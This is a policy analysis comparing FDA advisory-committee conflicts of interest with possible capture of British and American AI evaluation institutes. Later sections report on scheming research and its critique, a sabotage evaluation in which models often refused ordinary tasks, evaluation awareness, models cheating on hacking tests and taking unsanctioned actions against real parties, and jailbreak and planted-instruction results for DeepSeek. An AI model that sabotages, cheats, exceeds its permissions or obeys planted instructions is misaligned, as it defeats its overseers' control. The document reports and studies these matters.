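Before an FDA meeting, each member fills in a form about investments, jobs, patents, research contracts and recent consulting or speaking. Under the rules of the mid-2000s, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, or more than 15% of their wealth. It could grant a waiver for smaller interests. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* gives two tests for a waiver: whether the interest was too small to affect the person's integrity, and whether the agency's need for the person outweighed the conflict. Congress later tightened the rules, then relaxed them in 2012.

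A member with a more serious conflict might have to attend without voting, or recuse themselves by staying away altogether. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, found that about 1% of appearances by committee members ended in recusal, and the transcripts explained only 4 of the 22 cases.

In January 2002 the FDA began to require more detailed disclosures from advisers at meetings about specific products. They had to state the kind of tie, its value within a range, and whether it was with the drug's maker or a competitor, and nearly all did. But they did not have to name the competitor, and the share of disclosures that named one fell from 54% to 1%. Even so, outsiders could learn far more about these advisers than about staff at the American AI centre, whose financial disclosures are confidential.

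### How members with conflicts voted

In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. If the first group had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

Peter Lurie and his colleagues at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, examined whether this was typical. They read the transcripts of 221 meetings held by 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict. For the 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, they recounted the votes without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, usually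 by about three votes, became more favourable at eight and stayed the same at four, but the majority never changed sides.

The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that excluding conflicted voters would not have changed the result of any of the 221 meetings. Supporters of the FDA welcomed this as proof that its conflict rules worked, but only 43 of those meetings had both a suitable vote and a conflicted voter. The count also omits the one known case in which conflicted votes decided the result, the COX-2 meeting, because it took place just after the study period.

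Lurie and colleagues also compared individuals at the same meeting. Those with any conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than those without. The effect came from people with ties to a competitor, who were 20% more likely to support it. Data on ties to the drug's own maker came from only 11 meetings and showed no clear effect. A member who votes for a rival of the company that pays him is probably not returning a favour, unless approval of one drug helps similar ones. Scientists who work with companies may tend to think well of new drugs, which would be closer to Kwak's cultural capture than to bribery.

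A much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), separated these ties more carefully, analysing 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. RAPS's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees* reports that members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval tended to favour it, while members who also had ties to other firms did not.

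Suppose a member with no ties would be equally likely to vote either way. With Pham-Kanter's odds ratio of 1.49, an exclusive tie to the sponsor would raise the probability of a favourable vote to about 60%. For a member who sat on the sponsor's advisory board and no other company's, it would be about 83%. Ties to both the sponsor and its competitors would raise it to about 54%, and that difference from 50% could easily be chance. People with several clients may be less anxious to please any one of them, or companies may compete to hire experts known for their independence, but the votes alone cannot show which explanation is right.

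James Cooper of George Mason University and Joseph Golec of the University of Connecticut compared committee votes with objective criteria and found that committees with conflicted members more often made recommendations consistent with those criteria, according to Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds "Conflicts of Interest" Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015). They concluded that strict conflict-of-interest rules keep out well-qualified people. This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result, because someone can know more than the rest of a committee and still favour one company.

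The kind of tie therefore matters more than whether one exists. A government that asks AI evaluators only whether they have worked for a developer would not distinguish someone who has advised three rival companies from someone whose only client is the company under test. Similarly, in the safety community, a researcher whose whole career has depended on one foundation has something like an exclusive tie, unlike one who has also had university and government money. The comparison is imperfect, since a foundation has no product awaiting approval and it is harder to say which test result would please it.

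Future jobs can also tie reviewers to the drug industry. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, traced the careers of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. They reported in 2016 that 26 had left the agency and 15 of them later worked or consulted for the drug industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. In The Scientist's *Q&A*, Prasad said the prospect of such a job could make a reviewer "want to be agreeable".

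Bien and Prasad found no impropriety, but they counted reviewers' later jobs and did not examine their decisions, so their study cannot show whether reviewers favoured future employers as the patent examiners did. Experienced cancer-drug reviewers also have few other places to use their skills.

### AIDS activists and tobacco researchers

The closest precedent for recruiting advocates of a cause comes from AIDS research in the United States. In October 1988 more than 1,000 people surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to experimental AIDS drugs. ACT UP, a protest movement founded in New York the year before, organised the demonstration. Some of its members had taught themselves virology and trial design, with help from a retired chemist, Iris Long. By 1990 activists were joining the committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the government-funded network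 that tested most of the drugs. Anthony Fauci, whose institute paid for the network, supported them. The FDA soon began to include patient representatives when its advisers considered AIDS drugs.

The activists changed how researchers ran trials. Many trials had barred participants from taking other medicines, including some that prevented a deadly pneumonia. Activists argued that this was cruel and produced bad data, because desperate patients secretly broke the rules. Researchers relaxed many of these restrictions. The government also created a "parallel track", which let patients who could not join a trial take the drug being tested. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market on early evidence such as blood test results. Drug companies and officials who wanted less regulation were also pressing for faster approval, so the activists were only partly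 responsible for it.

Some scientists objected to having untrained campaigners in technical meetings. Others feared that patients who could get a drug elsewhere would not join trials, so nobody would find out whether it worked. The second worry was well founded. In 1993 a large British and French trial called Concorde found that giving the drug AZT to people before they had symptoms did not help them live longer, although American doctors had been prescribing it that way for several years.

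Some activists who had entered the drug-approval system to speed it up later asked for better evidence. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA not to rush approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of AIDS drugs, without a larger trial. Other activists were furious, and the group lost some standing in the movement. The FDA approved the drug under the faster procedure at the end of 1995.

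That history is mildly encouraging about hiring AI safety researchers, but the situations differ in important ways. The activists joined committees that other people ran, where trained scientists could argue with them. Many had the disease themselves, so they had an obvious right to be heard about the risks of an untested drug. AI safety researchers say they are protecting the public, most of whom never asked them to. Deaths and survivals in AIDS trials could also prove an activist wrong within a few years, whereas a belief about a future AI catastrophe may go untested for much longer.

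Advocates for a cause can also have financial ties to industry. Of the patient groups that spoke at the public part of the meetings Lurie studied, 44 disclosed that they themselves had a financial tie. In 32 of those cases, the money came from a company with a product at stake. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) write in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to such ties among its patient and consumer representatives than to conflicts among its scientists.

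Companies have also used conflict rules against their critics. In 2011 an FDA committee concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. Two tobacco companies, Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds, sued over three of its members, who had earned money as expert witnesses against the industry or as consultants to makers of quit-smoking products. A federal judge agreed in 2014 that these were conflicts and barred the FDA from relying on the report. The report stayed out of use for a year and a half, until an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2016 because the companies had not shown that the appointments harmed them. The appeals court did not decide whether the members had been unfit to serve. The three researchers probably had firm views about smoking, but they also knew a great deal about it.

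### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing anti-vaccine activist, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines, and its recommendations help determine what insurers must cover. Kennedy said a "clean sweep" would restore public confidence and that conflicts of interest must not influence the agencies' advice.

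At his confirmation hearing in January, he had claimed that 97% of ACIP's members had conflicts. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* traces the figure to a 2009 audit, which found omissions on forms that members of all the CDC's advisory bodies filed in 2007. Such omissions don't necessarily indicate conflicts. *Study disputes claims of rampant conflicts of interest within ACIP and VRBAC* (Eglovitch, 2025) instead links the claim to a 2000 congressional report on a single vaccine. Both documents are too old to show whether members of the 2025 committee had conflicts.

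Two of the people who checked the claim had spent years documenting conflicts at the FDA. Genevieve Kanter, who wrote the 2014 voting study as Pham-Kanter, worked with Toni Mankowitz and Peter Lurie to count the conflicts that vaccine advisers reported between 2000 and 2024. The rate of reported conflicts at ACIP peaked at 43% in the early 2000s and fell to 5% by 2024, according to CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*. Since 2016 it had averaged 6.2%, or about one member per meeting on a committee of 17. Members were supposed to stand aside from discussions and votes on products for which they had a conflict.

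Most of the conflicts were research grants. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows*, less than 1% of those reported since 2016 involved personal income from vaccine makers, such as consulting fees or shares. Kennedy's accusation would have been much fairer two decades earlier. The figures depend on members' own disclosure forms, which the 2009 audit gives reason not to trust completely. But the researchers also counted some ties that the government does not treat as conflicts, which would make the true rate lower.

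Kennedy named eight replacements two days after the dismissals and added others over the following months. Voices for Vaccines, a group that promotes vaccination, described the first eight in its *Statement Concerning June 2025 ACIP Meeting* as varied, with experience ranging from paediatrics and biostatistics to anti-vaccine advocacy. The fullest review of the appointees' qualifications came in a lawsuit by the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups. Federal judge Brian Murphy (2026) found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that at most six of the 15 people then on the committee had meaningful experience with vaccines. Two of the six were recent appointees whom he assumed to be qualified.

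Murphy could find no vaccine expertise in six others: a pharmacist, an obstetrician, a psychiatrist, a children's heart specialist, an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon. He thought three more had some relevant experience, but not enough. One was a professor of operations management who had posted two papers on vaccines, both in 2025. Another had worked on early mRNA technology more than 30 years earlier. Murphy accepted that many members were experts in their own fields, and that they might have experience the government had not told him about.

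In June 2025 the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it stopped routinely recommending COVID-19 vaccines and left the decision to each patient and a health professional. In December it voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose given at birth, an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. The CDC adopted all three changes.

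The government also sometimes bypassed the committee. In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy, without consulting ACIP, ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026, the CDC's acting director cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without a recommendation even from the new members.

Accusing a body of capture can give the accuser power over it, so it is useful to check whether the remedy fits the complaint. Kennedy could have addressed conflicts of interest by removing the members who had them or enforcing recusal more strictly. Instead he dismissed everyone and chose their successors without the usual process, which took about two years and required candidates to submit conflict-of-interest forms. He also removed representatives of medical societies from ACIP's working groups, calling their organisations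 "special interest groups". He may sincerely have believed that industry controlled the committee, but he still put it under political control by choosing nearly all the advisers on a subject on which he had campaigned for years. The same check applies when an administration removes an AI official over ties to a company, as reportedly happened to Collin Burns.

On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended 13 of the new appointments, all the votes the new members had taken, and the January cut to the childhood vaccine schedule. The order was preliminary and did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. It was based on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to be "fairly balanced" in viewpoint and in the functions they perform. The medical groups had also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's views on vaccines and that he had improperly influenced the committee.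 Murphy could decide the case on the members' qualifications and how Kennedy had appointed them, so he did not need to rule on improper influence. Qualifications and appointment procedures are much easier to establish than whether a shared belief has corrupted someone's judgement. The act does not cover ordinary salaried staff, so a critic could not use it to challenge the hiring of AI evaluators.

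The weakest part of the order is its breadth. Murphy suspended all 13 challenged appointments, although he had criticised the qualifications of only nine appointees. He reasoned that the flawed process had tainted the whole group, and that a judge should not pick a committee by vetoing individuals. In its *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the government pointed out that it had asked him to suspend only as many appointments as needed to restore balance. It appealed against the suspension of the appointments but not the rest of the order.

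At the appeal hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The court had not ruled by mid-October. ACIP had not met since Murphy's order and had cancelled two meetings. The government said the committee lacked the quorum to issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines.

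## Telling recruitment from capture in the institutes' record

The British and American institutes have published dozens of test results, and ministers have put some of their instructions in writing. Unlike the FDA's advisers, AI evaluators do not cast votes that outsiders can compare with a list of payments, but critics and defenders can both use the institutes' record if they first agree on what capture would look like in it.

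### What each charge predicts

| | Ideological capture | Industry capture | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics | Catastrophic risks keep most of the effort even after ministers ask for other work or the evidence changes | Tests that companies find useful, and few checks on whether they keep their safety promises | Topics change with the government and suit its public message |
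| Direction of errors | Danger overstated for every developer | Partner companies look safer or more impressive than they are | Errors favour the government's message |
| Publication | Alarming results appear and reassuring ones do not | Results that would hurt a partner come out late, softened or not at all | Results that would embarrass the government do not appear |
| Grants and contracts | Money goes to organisations in the same network, with little competition | Money, or influence over methods, goes to the companies under test | Money goes to the government's allies |
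| Evidence against the charge | Published null results, and staff who criticise the community's research | Prompt, specific findings against companies that supply access | Findings that contradict what ministers say in public |

An alarming result about a partner company is evidence against industry capture, because the company would usually prefer that it not be published, but an ideologically captured institute would gladly publish it. A reassuring result is evidence against ideological capture but only weak evidence against industry capture. An institute therefore needs to have published both kinds to answer both charges. Even a clear pattern in the results would not meet Carpenter's standard of proof, which also requires evidence that the group suspected of capture worked for the change.

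### Fourteen hires out of twenty

Suppose an institute hires 20 evaluators, 14 of them from safety organisations. Whether that is suspicious depends on the candidate pool, meaning the people who could do the job and might accept it.

If each of 20 hires is an independent draw from a pool in which a share *p* comes from safety organisations, the chance of exactly *k* such hires is C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 20. Adding the chances for *k* = 14 to 20 gives the chance of at least 14 such hires. If safety organisations supply 60% of the pool, it is about 0.25, so about one institute in four would hire at least 14 by chance. At 50% it is about 0.06. At 30% it is about 0.0003, or roughly one in 4,000.

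Safety organisations could account for 60% or 30% of qualified candidates in the same labour market. Suppose 100 people have tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, 60 of them at safety organisations. If the pool also includes 100 security testers, biologists and trial designers who could learn the rest of the job in a few months, those 60 make up 30% of it. The dispute is therefore about who counts as qualified, and the answer varies by post. The narrow pool is realistic for a job in elicitation, and the wide one for designing test networks or running trials.

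The formula is also valid only if hires are independent, which they rarely are. If one recruit recommends three former colleagues, lopsided intakes become more common even if nobody favours a cause. Low pay has a similar effect because it puts off people who are less worried about AI.

Even the one-in-4,000 result would show only that the institute had not drawn evenly from the wider pool, not that its findings were skewed. The 14 might spend their time building test networks to a specification written by former intelligence officers. An intake that matched the pool perfectly could also hide a problem if everyone who chose the topics came from the safety community. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the real institutes, because the Civil Service Commission's published list omits previous employers and nobody has counted the pool.

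### Topics and ministers' orders

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Safety Institute's new name and remit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would study, and said its new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. He added that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

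Kyle, an elected minister, thus accepted in writing that the institute should study the topic critics most associate with the safety community. But he cited as evidence the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the institute's advisory board. The institute had coordinated the report's interim version in 2024. Advising ministers is normal work for a government laboratory, but it is also how an ideological group would promote its agenda, so Kyle's letter is not fully independent evidence that the agenda came from him.

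The change of remit is also a weak test of whether staff follow orders, because ministers seem to have confirmed an agenda that the institute already had. When they announced the change, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The AI Security Institute's index of its posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, supports them, since no title from before the announcement mentions bias or discrimination.

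The same index lists about 70 posts between the change of remit and the end of October 2026, which give a rough picture of what the institute did next. Judging by their titles and summaries, the largest group, about 17, is mainly about models that deceive, sabotage, cheat or escape human control. Roughly nine posts are about hacking, four about how models influence people, and two about biology. Three are about crimes such as fraud and child abuse, for which ministers created a new team.

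This is the best evidence of slant in the British record, though counting posts is a poor way to measure effort. The institute has good reason to keep its biological results secret, and work on child abuse images may produce advice for the police rather than a blog post. A research tool for controlling models is much easier to publish. The index also includes work that a narrow group of believers in catastrophe would have had little reason to do, such as studies of political persuasion, chatbots that flatter their users, and productivity at work. A breakdown of staff time by topic would be better evidence than a count of titles.

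Outside critics objected to the remit for different reasons. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. AI Now (2025), an American research institute, criticised the closer ties to defence, arguing that security flaws in frontier models make them a threat in military use. Ministers publicly defended both choices and could have made them with different staff. Any neglect of bias by the government as a whole would show in the programmes Kyle named in his letter.

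In the United States, CAISI's evaluation topics more clearly followed government orders. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for foreign influence in them, and CAISI did so.

### Mythos and the outside checks

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is a useful test of which way the institutes' errors lean. Anthropic had called the model too dangerous to release. That claim suited people who fear AI and was also good publicity for Anthropic, so we would expect an inflated result from the British institute if either ideology or industry had captured it.

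Besides the attack on a simulated company network, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also openly acknowledged the limits of its simulated networks.

Outside researchers and developers found reasons to doubt Anthropic's account. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, two studies found that small, openly available models could reproduce most of the vulnerability analyses Anthropic had shown. One study came from AISLE, a company with its own AI bug-hunting business. One objection in the discussion in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* is that AISLE's models had received hints, and that even leading models failed without them. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, checked what Mythos had found in their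 code. SecurityWeek reported that three of the findings were already in the documentation, one was an ordinary bug, and the only real vulnerability was minor. Earlier AI tools had helped find 200 to 300 issues in curl, so there may have been little left to find.

These results mostly concern discovering flaws in software, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates from exploiting them. The institute's simulated networks depend heavily on exploitation and on carrying out a long plan. The sceptics' checks therefore do not contradict the institute, but they do not confirm its main result either, since few outsiders had access to Mythos. Epoch is not fully independent of the British institute, which paid it for a study in 2024.

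About three weeks after its Mythos findings, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This weakened Anthropic's claim to a unique model, so it is fair evidence against capture by Anthropic. It isn't evidence against ideological capture, because an institute inclined to stress AI's dangers would also have reason to report a second dangerous model.

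Comparing the two governments is more helpful here. British evaluators who wanted to raise the alarm would exaggerate how close downloadable models are to the best closed ones, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have copies. American evaluators under pressure to praise American products would exaggerate the gap. At first sight, the published numbers fit both suspicions. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, while NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that Chinese model about eight months behind.

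But the British figure covers only hacking, while the American one combines five subjects. When both bodies tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, they both found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, the British institute on its shorter tasks and CAISI in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The agreement is reassuring, but the two bodies work closely together and CAISI has used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, so a flaw in a shared method could mislead them both.

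The British post contains one piece of evidence for each side. It acknowledges that the tests probably underestimated the open models slightly because the team had not tried hard to get their best performance, an error that would make the danger look smaller. But the institute had measured a wider, more reassuring gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and it kept that result internal until July 2026, when it could report that the gap had narrowed. An institute that wanted to alarm people might do this, but so might one that had not got round to writing up a routine result.

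### The American evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and NIST summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than the American models to obey malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

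The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a "hit piece" and noted that it contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. He was right to separate weak security from hostile intent, which Lutnick's statement blurred. But Hartford's inference about motive is opinion, and the absence of a backdoor does not rebut the 94% figure. A better objection is that safeguards matter less in a downloadable model, because users can remove them.

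Political preferences also influenced what CAISI measured. It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. Its later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, included a "CCP alignment score", according to NIST. The White House had asked for work on foreign influence, and a government buyer might reasonably want this information. Still, a score for one party's narratives cannot establish whether a model is politically neutral.

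The 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 is harder to dismiss as propaganda. CAISI assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds.

Much of that gap came from tests that outsiders cannot run. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, DeepSeek scored 74% and GPT-5.5 81%. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers cannot train on the answers to a private test, so PortBench may be the truer comparison, but readers have to trust CAISI that the tasks are fair. CAISI did take the sensible precautions of choosing its overall set of tests before seeing the results and reproducing one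 of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

CAISI also reported findings that an American official promoting American products would not have wanted. In 2025 it had found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable downloadable model in the world when it came out. Political control over the measurements therefore looks weak, even though ministers chose the subject and the language around it.

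In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since 2025, every model-specific evaluation that NIST lists has been of a Chinese model, with American models as the standard for comparison. These evaluations kept appearing after the order to stop publishing that Budd (2026) asked the White House about in June. CAISI has also tested many American models, so somebody is deciding not to release those results. Political control would explain this, since withholding the results spares the government embarrassment about American products. Industry capture would also explain it, as would a confidentiality clause that companies demanded in return for early access. The published record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

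### Dissent and null results

In July 2025 twelve researchers at the British institute attacked some of the safety community's best-known work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). The paper examined claims that AI models "scheme", or secretly pursue goals their makers did not intend. It compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those projects produced memorable anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

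Summerfield and colleagues thought scheming research relied too much on striking examples and often lacked control conditions. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers and then reported that it could underperform on purpose. Researchers in another counted some unexpected chess moves as attempts to hack the game. In others, a model received two conflicting instructions and sometimes followed the more sinister one. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that a model given conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to choose would behave in much the same way, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. The studies they criticised included the insider-trading demonstration that Apollo had presented at the Bletchley summit.

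The paper also repeats some of what the House Science Committee said in 2023. The paper found that none of the main scheming studies it cited seemed to have passed formal peer review, and that most came from overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community" at risk of "groupthink". Its lead author was one of the institute's research directors, and it thanks Geoffrey Irving, then the chief scientist, for his comments. An institute controlled by true believers would probably not have let its senior scientists publish this.

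The paper is limited evidence, though, because Summerfield and colleagues criticised other people's studies and did not ask whether their own institute spent too much on the subject. They wrote that they wanted better research because they took the risks seriously. Staff can disagree openly about methods and still share an assumption about what deserves study.

The institute's later work on the subject followed some of their advice. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants in an AI company. The team varied the purpose of the research and whether the research threatened to replace the model, to compare conditions. An automatic grader flagged some transcripts for apparent sabotage, but people who read a sample of them found only false alarms. The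 team reported no sabotage, though two models often refused to help.

The researchers also found a bias in their own test setup. A second AI model, instructed to look for misbehaviour, ran the conversations and sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them sound worrying. For example, it changed a project on improving a model's mathematics into one on doing students' homework for them. This produced extra refusals, so the researchers removed the instruction for a set of ordinary tasks and reported those results separately.

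Null results like this one matter because selective publication can make a nonexistent danger look real. Suppose an institute runs 40 tests for a danger that does not exist, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It should expect two false alarms, and if it publishes only those, readers will see a pattern.

Souly and colleagues warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught. A sceptic could object that this caveat lets a believer explain away any null result, but the researchers had evidence for it. Models could barely distinguish the simulated office from real use when the task was ordinary, but they could often recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests. They still used the term "evaluation awareness", which Summerfield and colleagues had criticised for implying too much about what goes on inside a model.

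Events in 2026 made the worry about loss of control look less like a product of contrived experiments. In July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The tests were a routine evaluation of hacking ability and were not designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a paper on the incident, cites separate disclosures about models from Meta and Google. A handful of incidents cannot establish how often such things happen, but the safety community had predicted events of this kind, which many of its critics had called fantasy.

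The incident also tested whether the institute would publish bad news. It embarrassed the institute, whose own precautions had failed, and two companies the institute depends on for access. The institute disclosed the incident within about a week and named both companies.

### Grants and partners

The British institute's grants lean towards the safety community's interests. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants and a total fund of £27 million, including money from outside partners. A separate programme on "systemic safety", which covers how society can cope with AI, made 20 awards in 2025 of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most. The alignment fund is almost seven times that maximum, although the partners' contributions make it impossible to say what share of the institute's own budget went to alignment.

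An institute can prefer a subject without favouring its friends. The systemic safety programme invited applications from universities, companies and civil society, which made it more open than the grants NIST was planning in 2023. The payment to Epoch is closer to what critics have in mind, because Epoch was a well-known research group in the same small field, and the subject, AI that automates AI research, is a favourite of that field. But this was one commission, and Epoch was an obvious candidate. To show favouritism, a critic would need to find better proposals that were rejected.

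The AI Security Institute's closest partners are the companies it tests. In its review of 2025, the institute described an agreement with Google DeepMind for shared data and joint publications, and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. The press release that announced the institute's changed remit also announced a deal between the government and Anthropic to promote economic growth, so the government was seeking economic benefits from a company that its own institute had to examine.

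So far the institute's published findings do not seem to favour AI developers. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. In September 2026 the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. It also reported that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Goodwill could still have softened its conclusions in work that the public cannot see.

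### Tests that outsiders cannot run

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an academic review of AI governance, rates the British institute's accountability as adequate. It considers the institute more open than any voluntary scheme because the institute publishes evaluations and offers free testing software. That is fair, but much of the institute's research stays private. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public analysis of trends across its tests, came out two years after testing began.

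Outsiders lack different information for testing each charge. To test for ideological capture, they would need a list of every evaluation the institute completed, including those that found nothing, and a record of how many people worked on each topic. The names and scores of unsuccessful grant applicants would also help. To test for political control, it would help to see ministers' private requests and the reasons for withholding a finished report. Some of these records would reveal secrets about weapons, but a count of completed and published tests by subject would not.

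Industry capture would be the easiest to check with the right documents. Companies see findings before the public does, so comparing the draft a company received with the published version would show what changed. Neither institute appears to have released both versions of a report.

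## Safeguards, and what happens when experts are excluded by affiliation

Most governments have long-standing rules for officials who have money at stake in their decisions. These rules can reduce the risk of industry capture, but an evaluator who owns no shares and wants no company job could follow them all and still steer an institute towards the danger that worries them most. Guarding against that means exposing the work to people who think differently. In April 2026 the American government took a cruder approach when it removed the new head of its testing centre, reportedly because of where he had worked.

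### Shares and former employers

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and the others depend on it, because nobody can ask an official to stand aside over an unknown interest. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that evaluations should report who ran a test and on what terms, because these details affect how far readers should trust the result. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, discloses in every public report whether it received funding for the work. Staff at the American centre disclose their finances in confidence, so readers of its evaluations don't get comparable information. Disclosure also doesn't remove the interest, and many FDA advisers voted after declaring a conflict.

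Divestment removes an expert's financial conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, the chair of the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The New York Times put the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At those valuations, a £10,000 holding would have grown to £2.25 million, before dilution from any new shares. Hogarth said that because he had a mortgage to pay, selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

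After the sale, Hogarth could no longer profit from a flattering report on Anthropic. He presumably kept whatever opinion of the company had led him to invest, which no rule could have made him give up.

Engineers may find it harder than investors do to sell their shares in AI companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that many experts hold such shares and that people who have left a private company may be unable to sell at short notice. Excluding everyone who holds shares could leave too few qualified auditors. The paper therefore recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. A government could likewise bar whoever signs off an evaluation from holding a direct stake in the company, and require the engineers who run it to disclose theirs.

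Recusal is the usual remedy when an official can't sell a holding, or when the tie is a former job. American ethics rules normally require officials to stand aside for a year from specific matters involving a recent employer. Recusal is fairly simple for a lawyer, whose cases are separate, but evaluators compare models with one another. A director who stood aside from tests of Anthropic's models would still choose the tests for OpenAI's, and a bad result for OpenAI could help Anthropic. The FDA's experience is mildly reassuring, since advisers with ties to a competitor judged the drug under review more favorably.

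The bigger problem with recusal is that it may exclude an official from the most important decisions. In spring 2026 the model that most worried governments was Anthropic's Mythos, and a director who had just left Anthropic would have had to leave decisions about it to someone else.

### Jobs after government

Rishi Sunak, who launched the British institute as prime minister, applied in 2025 to become a paid, part-time adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted former ministers' jobs, did not think anyone could reasonably see the post as a reward for what he had done in office (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). Sunak had made no decisions specific to Anthropic and had met the company once in a small group, at a round table in May 2023.

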